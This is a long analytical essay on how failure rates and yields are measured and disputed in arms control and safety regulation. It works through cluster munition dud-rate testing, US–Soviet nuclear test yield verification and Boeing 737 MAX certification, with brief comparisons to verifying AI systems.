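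The target was a flat field of sand and hard gravel, ideal for an impact fuze, which needs a sharp knock. Sensors recorded whether the impact fuze or the self-destruct mechanism caused each explosion, and the self-destruct mechanism caused only 26 of the 9,304. It had also failed in nine duds that were armed. The trial had therefore tested the impact fuze more than 9,000 times but its backup only 35 times, and the backup worked in 74% of those cases. Without the self-destruct mechanism, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38%, not much worse than the 1.11% with it.

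On soft ground the backup would matter far more. If mud or thick vegetation made 10% of the impact fuzes fail, and the backup still worked 74% of the time, about 2.5% of the bomblets would land armed and fail to explode. If another 1% never armed, as in the Norwegian trial, the total failure rate would be about 3.6% for the same weapon.

The firing charge also affected the failure rate. A larger charge makes the shell fly and spin faster. The bomblets sit inside one another like stacked cups, and when the spin throws them outwards, one can lever against the next and crimp the slot its slide has to move in. With four modules of propellant, 0.92% of the Norwegian bomblets failed, and with five, 1.47%. The published average of 1.11% therefore depended on how many shells the army fired with each charge. Norwegian guns could not use six modules, but the longer-barrelled guns of Britain, Germany,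 Israel and Switzerland could. Nobody outside the Israeli army knew which charge it had used in Lebanon, though armies usually fire this type of shell with large charges.

Test crews also have time to check their settings. In combat, a tired crew can set the timer wrongly, and the shell then opens too low or not at all. At Hjerkinn, the army stopped firing for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because the noise interfered with the acoustic sensors.

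The effect of age is harder to judge. The Norwegian bomblets were 8 or 9 years old, while those in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were about 16. King and colleagues think the age difference mattered little because the ammunition was well kept, but they warn that the burning delay in a self-destruct fuze ages faster than other parts. About half the duds from shells that had opened normally in Lebanon were armed, compared with 9 of 104 in Norway, so ageing could explain part of the difference.

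Soft ground is probably not the main reason the munitions failed far more often in Lebanon than in tests. The fields there were mostly hard and lightly planted, the weather was good, and the Israeli crews were not under fire. The study doesn't measure how much each cause contributed to the gap, so a manufacturer could not predict the failure rate in the next war by multiplying its test result by ten. The gap might be wider on wetter ground.

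### How many bomblets a 1% claim needs

The study's statistical annex sets out what a test would have to show. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester who sees s failures among n bomblets needs

P(s or fewer failures in n trials, if the true rate is p) ≤ 0.05

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is "below 1%" requires 299 trials if no bomblets fail, 628 if two fail, and 773 if three fail. A test of 10,000 bomblets supports the claim only if it leaves at most 83 duds.

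Norway's most comprehensive test of cluster munitions to that point left 104 duds from 9,408 bomblets, or about 1.1%. The overall result neither supports nor refutes the claim that the weapon met the national limit of 1%, because a stockpile that failed exactly 1% of the time would leave 104 or more duds in about one such trial in six.

At the lower charge, 58 of the 6,272 M85 bomblets were duds. That is a rate of 0.92%, but it doesn't pass the test because the formula allows only 49 duds. At the higher charge, 46 of 3,136 were duds. If the true rate were 1%, we would expect about 31, and chance would produce 46 or more less than one time in a hundred, so the M85 did break the limit at that charge.

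The annex is too lenient in letting a tester who sees two failures carry on until the sample is big enough to allow for them. Every extension gives a bad weapon another chance to pass, so its overall chance of passing is higher than 5%. Fixing the sample size in advance avoids this but makes an expensive trial riskier for whoever is paying. King and colleagues considered a statistically adequate live-fire test unaffordable for advanced munitions that carry only a few costly bomblets.

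Governments can also get a lower average failure rate by combining trials. Britain's defence ministry combined the 2.3% rate from 2005 with the 0.74% rate from factory acceptance tests, and announced an overall rate of 1.9%.

### "Hazardous" duds

In February 2007, IMI told an Australian Senate inquiry that the M85 had a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% and compared this with rates of 20% to 40% for American bomblets. The comparison was misleading because IMI's rate covered only duds whose fuzes had armed, while the American figures included every dud.

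The usual claim for the M85, a failure rate below 1%, also counted every dud. In the Norwegian trial, all 104 duds give a failure rate of 1.11%, while the 9 armed ones give a hazardous dud rate of about 0.1%. IMI's 0.06% is therefore not absurd for a gravel range, but the annex's formula requires a test of 4,992 bomblets with no armed duds, or 7,905 with one, to support a claim of "below 0.06%". In Lebanon, where about half the duds were armed, the hazardous dud rate was around 5%.

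The difference between a dud and a dangerous dud could have decided which bomblets a treaty allowed. In May 2007, Germany proposed an immediate end to the use of bomblets with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more. If one dud in ten is armed, as in Norway, a type of bomblet could fail almost 10% of the time and still be allowed.

Tests by the Norwegian defence research institute showed that unarmed duds can explode, which weakens the case for ignoring them. The institute had expected to show that they were harmless. Its staff put unarmed duds into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Of 93 M85s, 18 exploded, as did 14 of 40 bomblets of a German type. The tests destroyed 32 cement mixers. Using inert bomblets, the researchers also found that a single light hammer blow could move the slide and arm the fuze.

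Half an hour in a cement mixer is harsher treatment than most duds will ever get. When the institute dropped unarmed M85s 12 metres onto a steel floor, up to three times each, only 2.4% exploded. Unarmed duds may well be less dangerous than armed ones, but leaving them out of the failure rate amounts to treating them as harmless, and a farmer who finds a dud can't be expected to know whether it is armed.

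### A rule about design

Delegates adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008. According to Østern (2025), in *M85 study revisited*, the M85 study informed the negotiations. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons, and Article 2 contains no failure rate. It exempts a munition with explosive bomblets, other than one made only for air defence, if it has all of these features:

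- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each of them weighs more than 4 kg;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs out.

The M85 falls far short of qualifying. Its shell holds 49 bomblets, which each weigh less than 300 grams, have no target sensor and use a burning delay instead of electronics.

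An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any. The limit on their number also means that an exempt munition can leave at most nine duds, even if everything in it fails. A full load from one American rocket launcher contains 7,728 bomblets, which would leave about 77 duds at a failure rate of 1%. The rule also addresses a danger that a limit on the failure rate cannot, because hundreds of bomblets spread over a wide area can kill civilians even if every one explodes on time.

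The drawback is that the rule would ban a perfectly reliable munition with ten submunitions and allow an unreliable one with nine. It also leaves some room for argument, because an inspector can't measure whether a sensor is "designed to detect and engage" one target. But that dispute is much narrower than one over the failure rate of every bomblet in every kind of terrain.

Major users and stockpilers stayed outside the treaty and sought a weaker agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states now discuss autonomous weapons. The 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. Inter Press Service reported that the draft included a provision on a 1% failure rate and dealt with self-destruct mechanisms. That March, Human Rights Watch (2011) objected that countries could still use the M85, and that nobody could verify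 a 1% limit that each state applied for itself.

Supporters of the ban could also be careless with numbers. One critic told Inter Press Service that weapons used in Lebanon had failed 15% to 30% of the time, despite a claimed failure rate below 1%. But that claim was about the M85, which the survey had found failed about 10% of the time. The higher rates fit the older American bomblets.

Any new CCW protocol requires consensus, and more than 50 of the 114 parties opposed the draft on the last day of the conference, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States had promoted the draft, even though the draft's main standards were looser than the American policy of not exporting cluster munitions that failed more than 1% of the time. It therefore remained unknown whether states could have agreed on a way to measure the 1%.

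### New claims of low dud rates

When the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, it said their failure rate was no higher than 2.35%. Norwegian People's Aid rejects this figure in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, citing decades of clearance records, and says the rate in combat will certainly be significantly higher. The shells contained older American bomblets without self-destruct fuzes.

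In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention. Its notice of withdrawal cited "significant advancements in the technology and precision of cluster munitions", including better safety mechanisms and self-destruct features. The passage, as Østern quotes it, doesn't include a specific munition or a failure rate, so no one could test its claims.

That September, Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study with its text unchanged. The organisation added that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully alters the study's conclusions, and that no manufacturer can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. A survey of one bomblet in one war is not enough to support the second claim. The physical argument for it is stronger, since any small bomblet needs a tiny fuze and has to survive being packed tightly and thrown out of a spinning shell. A year later,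 on September 16, 2026, the organisation presented a new technical study to the convention's members in Laos. Norwegian People's Aid's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the new study found no clear evidence that newer technology had overcome the humanitarian problems.

Production has resumed in Israel. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel has a three-year contract with the United States, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) dates the contract to September 2025 and says it covers both manufacture and delivery. The M85 survey cannot show that a newer bomblet will fail as often as the M85 did. To show that it fails less often, its maker would have to publish a count of all duds, armed or not, from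 tests on soft ground and at the highest charge. An army that used it would also have to release its firing records so that clearance teams could check the result.

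## How the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measuring nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the 1980s arguing about how to measure the size of an underground nuclear explosion, whereas the disputes over Patriot and the M85 were about how often a weapon worked. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a size limit that both had promised to keep, and the accusation depended largely on a correction for hot rock deep under Nevada. The two governments eventually agreed on how to measure explosions, after each had exploded a bomb while the other's scientists took readings.

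### A limit of 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground tests with a yield, or energy release, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007) recalls that the negotiators left a blank in the text for the two leaders to fill in.

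Monitoring had little to do with the limit they chose. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Experts thought that seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor any of the three limits.

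Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they were complying with it. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

### From ground motion to yield

Seismologists could easily detect a 150-kiloton test and tell it from an earthquake, but estimating its yield was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 1988 conference paper.

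An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth by compressing the rock, much as sound travels through air. A seismologist measures the largest swing in the first few seconds, divides it by the period of the wave, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the magnitude, m. The yield Y, in kilotons, then follows from

m = a + b log Y

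where the constants a and b come from earlier explosions of known yield.

American seismologists had derived their constants from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and absorbs less of it, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island and its yield, estimated with the Nevada formula, came out at 300 kilotons.

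Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote constants for both sites:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

An American analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get

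log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669, so Y ≈ 467 kilotons

By the Nevada formula, a legal Soviet test would look more than three times its actual size. The Soviet Union would have had to keep its tests to about 44 kilotons for the formula to put them below 150 kilotons. Another published formula for Nevada, in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), converts the same magnitude to about 373 kilotons.

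Analysts therefore subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes. For a 150-kiloton bomb, the first two formulas differ by 0.4 magnitude units. Subtracting only half of that would still make a legal 150-kiloton test look like 265 kilotons, and every further error of 0.1 would change the estimate by about a third. The US government kept its own constants secret, so these figures are illustrations, not the official estimates.

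### The charge of "likely" violations

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. The next year the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. It recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because its members wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet bombs. That precaution is sensible when planning a defence, but it makes a country that is obeying the limit appear to be breaking it. Van der Vink and Paine blame the precaution for the repeated accusations of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990.

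Some critics outside the government dropped the word "likely" from the accusation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treats Soviet violations as a fact and criticizes the treaty for lacking verification guarantees. The accusers also noted that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown about two years after the treaty took effect, as if the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it.

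Congress's technical advisers disagreed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) suggests that the Soviet Union might simply have moved its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. It also includes estimates by outside seismologists, who subtracted 0.35 from the magnitudes and calculated that the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986 had yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153.

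With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. Random error alone will make roughly half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons appear to be over the limit. Van der Vink directed this study, so it is not independent of his later article. However, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, also found that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

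The two sides of the American debate also interpreted the uncertainty differently. Officials put it at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton bomb would have less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that no government could plan on such luck. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton bomb would look legal about one time in five, and three in a row would all look legal about one time in 110.

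This reply works only for random error. If the correction for geology is wrong, it shifts every estimate in the same direction, and a cheat who knew about the error could exploit it repeatedly. More seismometers in the same places would not fix this error. The remedy was to calibrate the estimates by recording at least one explosion of known yield at the Soviet site.

In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the aim was to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "Right now we don't have that," he said, and gave this as his reason for calling violations likely. He was requiring Moscow to prove its compliance and treating the lack of proof as evidence of violations.

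### The cable and the seismometer

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about 10 metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and equipment at the surface records how quickly the intact part gets shorter. For a few thousandths of a second, the radius R of the shock wave in metres is roughly

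R = 6.29 × Y^(1/3) × (t / Y^(1/3))^0.475

where t is the time in milliseconds. If we collect the powers of Y, the radius at any given moment grows as Y^0.175, so doubling the yield pushes the shock wave only about 13% farther out. The distance between the bomb and the cable must therefore be very accurate. For yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

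The estimated yield also depends on which data analysts use. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, averaging the estimates over 4.5 milliseconds gives 110 kilotons, while averaging over a narrower window gives 60. Analysts know which window to use only from experience with similar rock.

The cable had the advantage of measuring the explosion within about 25 metres, where the temperature of the mantle makes no difference. The Reagan administration put the cable's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, describes remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification.

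Seismologists replied that they could estimate yields more precisely than the official uncertainty factor of two implied. An explosion also produces waves that travel along the surface or within the crust, and their random errors are independent of those in P waves. If each of n methods is uncertain by a factor of K, combining them reduces the factor to K^(1/√n). A factor of two therefore falls to about 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that also calibrating the Soviet site would reduce the factor to 1.3, the same as for CORRTEX. Garbin (1989), in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, used Nevada data to imitate an unfamiliar foreign site. The estimates nearly always became more precise when he restricted the comparison by area, yield range and position relative to the water table.

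Seismology also required no foreigners at the test site. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, describes hydrodynamic methods such as CORRTEX as more intrusive. Inspectors needed to know the properties of the rock and confirm the depth of the bomb, and the host had to limit the size of the bomb's canister. These limits would also apply in Nevada, where the American weapons laboratories considered them manageable for several years. CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, because the host had to announce each test and let foreigners drill.

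Van der Vink and Paine suspect that the administration favored CORRTEX because of this last weakness. A method that worked only at announced tests could not verify a complete ban, which the administration opposed. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. His account is good evidence of their motives, but those motives don't make the cable any less accurate.

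### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. This gave the NRDC access that the US government did not have. Paine later worked for the NRDC, so his account of the dispute is hardly neutral.

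The United States had passed up earlier chances to gather data on Soviet tests. In 1979 it proposed an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted, but the United States then decided that export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment. In 1987 the White House rejected a suggestion from members of Congress for 12 government stations, while complaining that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions.

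Under the NRDC agreement, Soviet engineers also set off chemical explosions of known size near the site. Khalturin and colleagues list three joint US–Soviet explosions from September 1987, two of 9 tons and one of 20. The 20-ton explosion blew out of the ground and registered a magnitude of only 2.7, while the smaller ones reached about 3.1. Knowing an explosion's size does little to help calibration if much of its energy escapes into the air.

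These shots helped seismologists learn how well waves travelled through the region, but even the largest was 7,500 times smaller than a bomb at the treaty limit. Only a government could supply a nuclear explosion of known yield. By allowing the stations, the Soviet Union showed that it would accept American instruments close to its test site. In April 1988 a group of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger network with the Soviet Academy.

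### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments opened new talks in November 1987, and the next month the Soviets agreed to let the Americans use CORRTEX on one or two Soviet explosions. In August 1988 several dozen Soviet scientists watched a test in Nevada, and in September the Americans took part in one at Semipalatinsk. The official purpose of this Joint Verification Experiment was hydrodynamic measurement, but seismologists could also record both explosions.

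| Explosion | Method | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | CORRTEX cables | 155 to 163 kilotons |
| Nevada | Distant Soviet seismometers | 140 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | Crustal waves at four seismic stations | 118 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | CORRTEX | Withheld by Washington |

The Nevada figures come from press reports. The method the United States favoured had put the yield of its own test above the treaty limit, as the Soviet news agency TASS pointed out, while the seismometer readings that Washington distrusted matched what TASS called the planned yield. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and it was probably right, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton explosion can give a reading anywhere from 108 to 182 kilotons. But the administration had been unwilling to make the same allowance for Soviet tests.

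One explosion cannot show which method is more accurate. The Soviet estimate may have been accurate by chance, and the actual yield can differ from the planned one.

Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, obtained the 118-kiloton estimate from four stations within 750 km of the Semipalatinsk test. They used a Nevada formula, but it was for waves that travel through the crust and largely bypass the hot mantle. It might still have needed some adjustment for Kazakhstan.

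The main value of the exercise lay in calibration. If the cable gives the yield of one explosion and seismometers give its magnitude, then

a = m − b log Y

An error of a factor of 1.3 in Y changes a by only 0.75 × log 1.3, or about 0.09. Halving the correction in the worked example left an error of 0.2, so a single shared explosion could remove much of the disagreement, although random scatter in the magnitude would add some error. The result would also apply to old recordings, so the Soviet Union risked exposure if it had cheated.

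It mattered that the Americans measured the yield themselves, because an independent measurement can expose an error that runs through all the published figures. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded crustal waves from four of them, and when the published yields were plotted against the wave measurements, all four fitted a straight line to within a factor of 1.3. *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions* (Ringdal, 1989) discusses comparisons of this kind. But the points would have fitted a line just as well if Moscow had understated every yield by the same percentage.

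The United States refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion or of five earlier tests on which Moscow had supplied data, so outsiders could not use the figures. A Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said that his side had suggested publishing them. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the figures, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The 1990 protocol

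In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and reported only that past evidence had suggested them. The two governments then completed a new verification protocol. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it provided for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, alongside hydrodynamic measurement and exchanges of data. Because the protocol included both methods, neither side had to admit that its preferred method was inferior. The experiment had already shown that each side could host the other's people and equipment at a real test.

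The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes this to the success of the experiment, but politics also helped. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had wanted "not to offend" Washington while seeking cuts in other weapons. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks before ratification, so the treaty in its final form never applied to a Soviet test.

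According to the National Academies, by 1997 the yields at the major test sites were known and the curves for medium-sized explosions were well established, thanks to cooperation between Russian and American seismologists.

### What software lacks

The two governments agreed on what a kiloton was and on the yield limit, and a country could measure its own yields to within about 10% by chemical analysis of the radioactive debris. Disputes about AI often begin with a more basic disagreement over what counts as a failure. A set of tasks with verified answers can serve as a reference, but a system's error rate on those tasks doesn't determine its error rate on different ones. Calibrating a test site, by contrast, gives a usable formula for later explosions in the same rock.

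The geology of Kazakhstan also stayed the same between tests, whereas a calibration based on one version of an AI model may not be accurate after an update.

Seismic waves cross borders, so a country can detect another's nuclear tests without its cooperation. An array in Norway detected a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away. But nobody outside an AI company can count the wrong answers that its model gives to other customers unless the company or those customers share their records.

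Both governments had bombs, test sites and secrets, so each could offer access in exchange for the same access. A police force and the people its cameras scan have nothing equivalent to exchange, so proposals for joint testing of AI would have to rely on law or contracts instead. Software does have the advantage that evaluators with access to a model can run the same version thousands of times, whereas the experiment gave each side a single explosion to measure at the other's site.

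## Aircraft certification, the Boeing 737 MAX and machine learning

An airliner may not carry passengers until a government has certified its design. Regulators and manufacturers have agreed for decades on what evidence certification requires, with mostly very good results. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign authorities, gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. But two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the aircraft had complied with the rules.

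### From a hazard to a number

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's report on the first crash, sets out how a manufacturer assesses a system such as the flight controls:

1. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list what the system does, ask what would happen if each function failed or misbehaved, and give each failure a severity class.
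2. In a preliminary safety assessment, they work out how the parts of the proposed design could contribute to those failures.
3. In a final safety assessment, they check that the finished design meets the requirements.

The severity class determines how rare a failure has to be. A 1988 FAA circular uses three classes, and KNKT gives these limits for them.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability |
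|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload | One in 10 million |
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or adds to the workload | One in 100,000 |

Industry guidance adds a "hazardous" class between major and catastrophic, for failures that leave the crew too overloaded to be relied on.

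The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from the accident record of earlier jets, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and shared the risk equally among them:

(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

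The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The figure of 100 catastrophic failure types was a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 such types, each exactly at the limit, would still meet the target but be ten times as dangerous as one with 100.

For hardware, engineers can reach such a small number by calculation. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent parts will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate to use in the calculation. Instead, the industry standard DO-178 assigns it a level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, describes how these levels follow from the requirements for the whole system, and how DO-178 requires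 a fully traceable development process. In the current version, DO-178C, developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D, none of which requires a measured failure rate.

### Why nobody tests to one in a billion

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete the 3 billion failure-free hours that the zero-failure rule requires for this target. Any relevant change to the design would restart the count.

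In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a faster way to measure reliability and found none. They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

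One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

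Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When the computer scientists Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An experiment can't establish that much more reliable programs fail independently, because a joint failure that occurs once in 10 million hours has about a 92% chance of not appearing in a century of testing.

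Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the reliability requirement or giving up on confirming it by experiment, and liked neither.

For software, regulators accept evidence about the development process in place of a measurement of reliability. Developers write down every requirement, trace it to the code, test the code against it and have other people review the work. Butler and Finelli explain why regulators need a substitute for measurement, but they don't argue that a careful process is a sufficient one. They say that the choice between design methods has to rest on extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning". The case for DO-178 has to rest on them too, since no feasible test could confirm that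 Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX updated a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. According to KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots wouldn't need simulator training.

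MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. Pilots could stop or reverse its movement of the stabiliser with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, and MCAS used only one at a time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how a mechanic in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air MAX on 28 October 2018. On the next flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser.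 They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The flight recorder showed electric trim movements about half a minute before impact, which would have been possible only with the power back on. MCAS then activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

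### An assumption about pilots

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below catastrophic in the scheme it used. The classification depended on what pilots would do. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations, and NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way;
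- this would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls;
- they would follow emergency procedures that they had memorised.

Boeing also followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. In that time, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees. If the crew did not respond, MCAS could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds at the same rate.

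On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, well within the guidance. But he didn't use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds the first time and eight the second. By the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds (47 kg) of force, above the 75-pound certification limit for a short two-handed effort. The crew that had survived the same problem the day before needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it.

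Boeing's simulator tests had made the right response look easier than it was. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots reacted, but they never simulated a faulty sensor. In both accidents, the bad sensor reading that triggered MCAS also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out the cause amid these warnings, and their manuals didn't mention MCAS.

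The function had also changed during development. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees in March 2016. Accounts conflict on what Boeing tested afterwards. NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the change in a simulator. One part of KNKT's report says that pilots evaluated the low-speed case in a simulator and rated it as minor, but another part says that nobody simulated the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's staff discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would trim after each.

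Because Boeing classed the failure as major, its engineers didn't have to trace the effects of each faulty part or calculate how combinations of faults could cause the failure, as they would have for a hazardous or catastrophic one. KNKT concludes that they missed a chance to notice that MCAS depended on one sensor. Boeing did analyse the sensors separately as part of the air data system, but it treated the worst case as two independent faults, with a combined probability well below one in a billion. That calculation didn't apply to MCAS, which a single bad sensor could trigger. If, hypothetically, each sensor gave one badly wrong reading in 100,000 hours, MCAS would receive false data 100,000 times as often as two independent sensors would fail together.

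### What the FAA left to Boeing

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to inspect every part of a new airliner, so American law lets it delegate much of the work. From 2009, it authorised Boeing employees to act on its behalf, for example by deciding whether a new design or major design change met the airworthiness standards. KNKT quotes a 2011 government audit which found that delegates at one unnamed manufacturer made about 90% of the compliance decisions for a new aircraft.

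The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the decisions on the MAX. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the team didn't consider the extent of delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. Some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's work.

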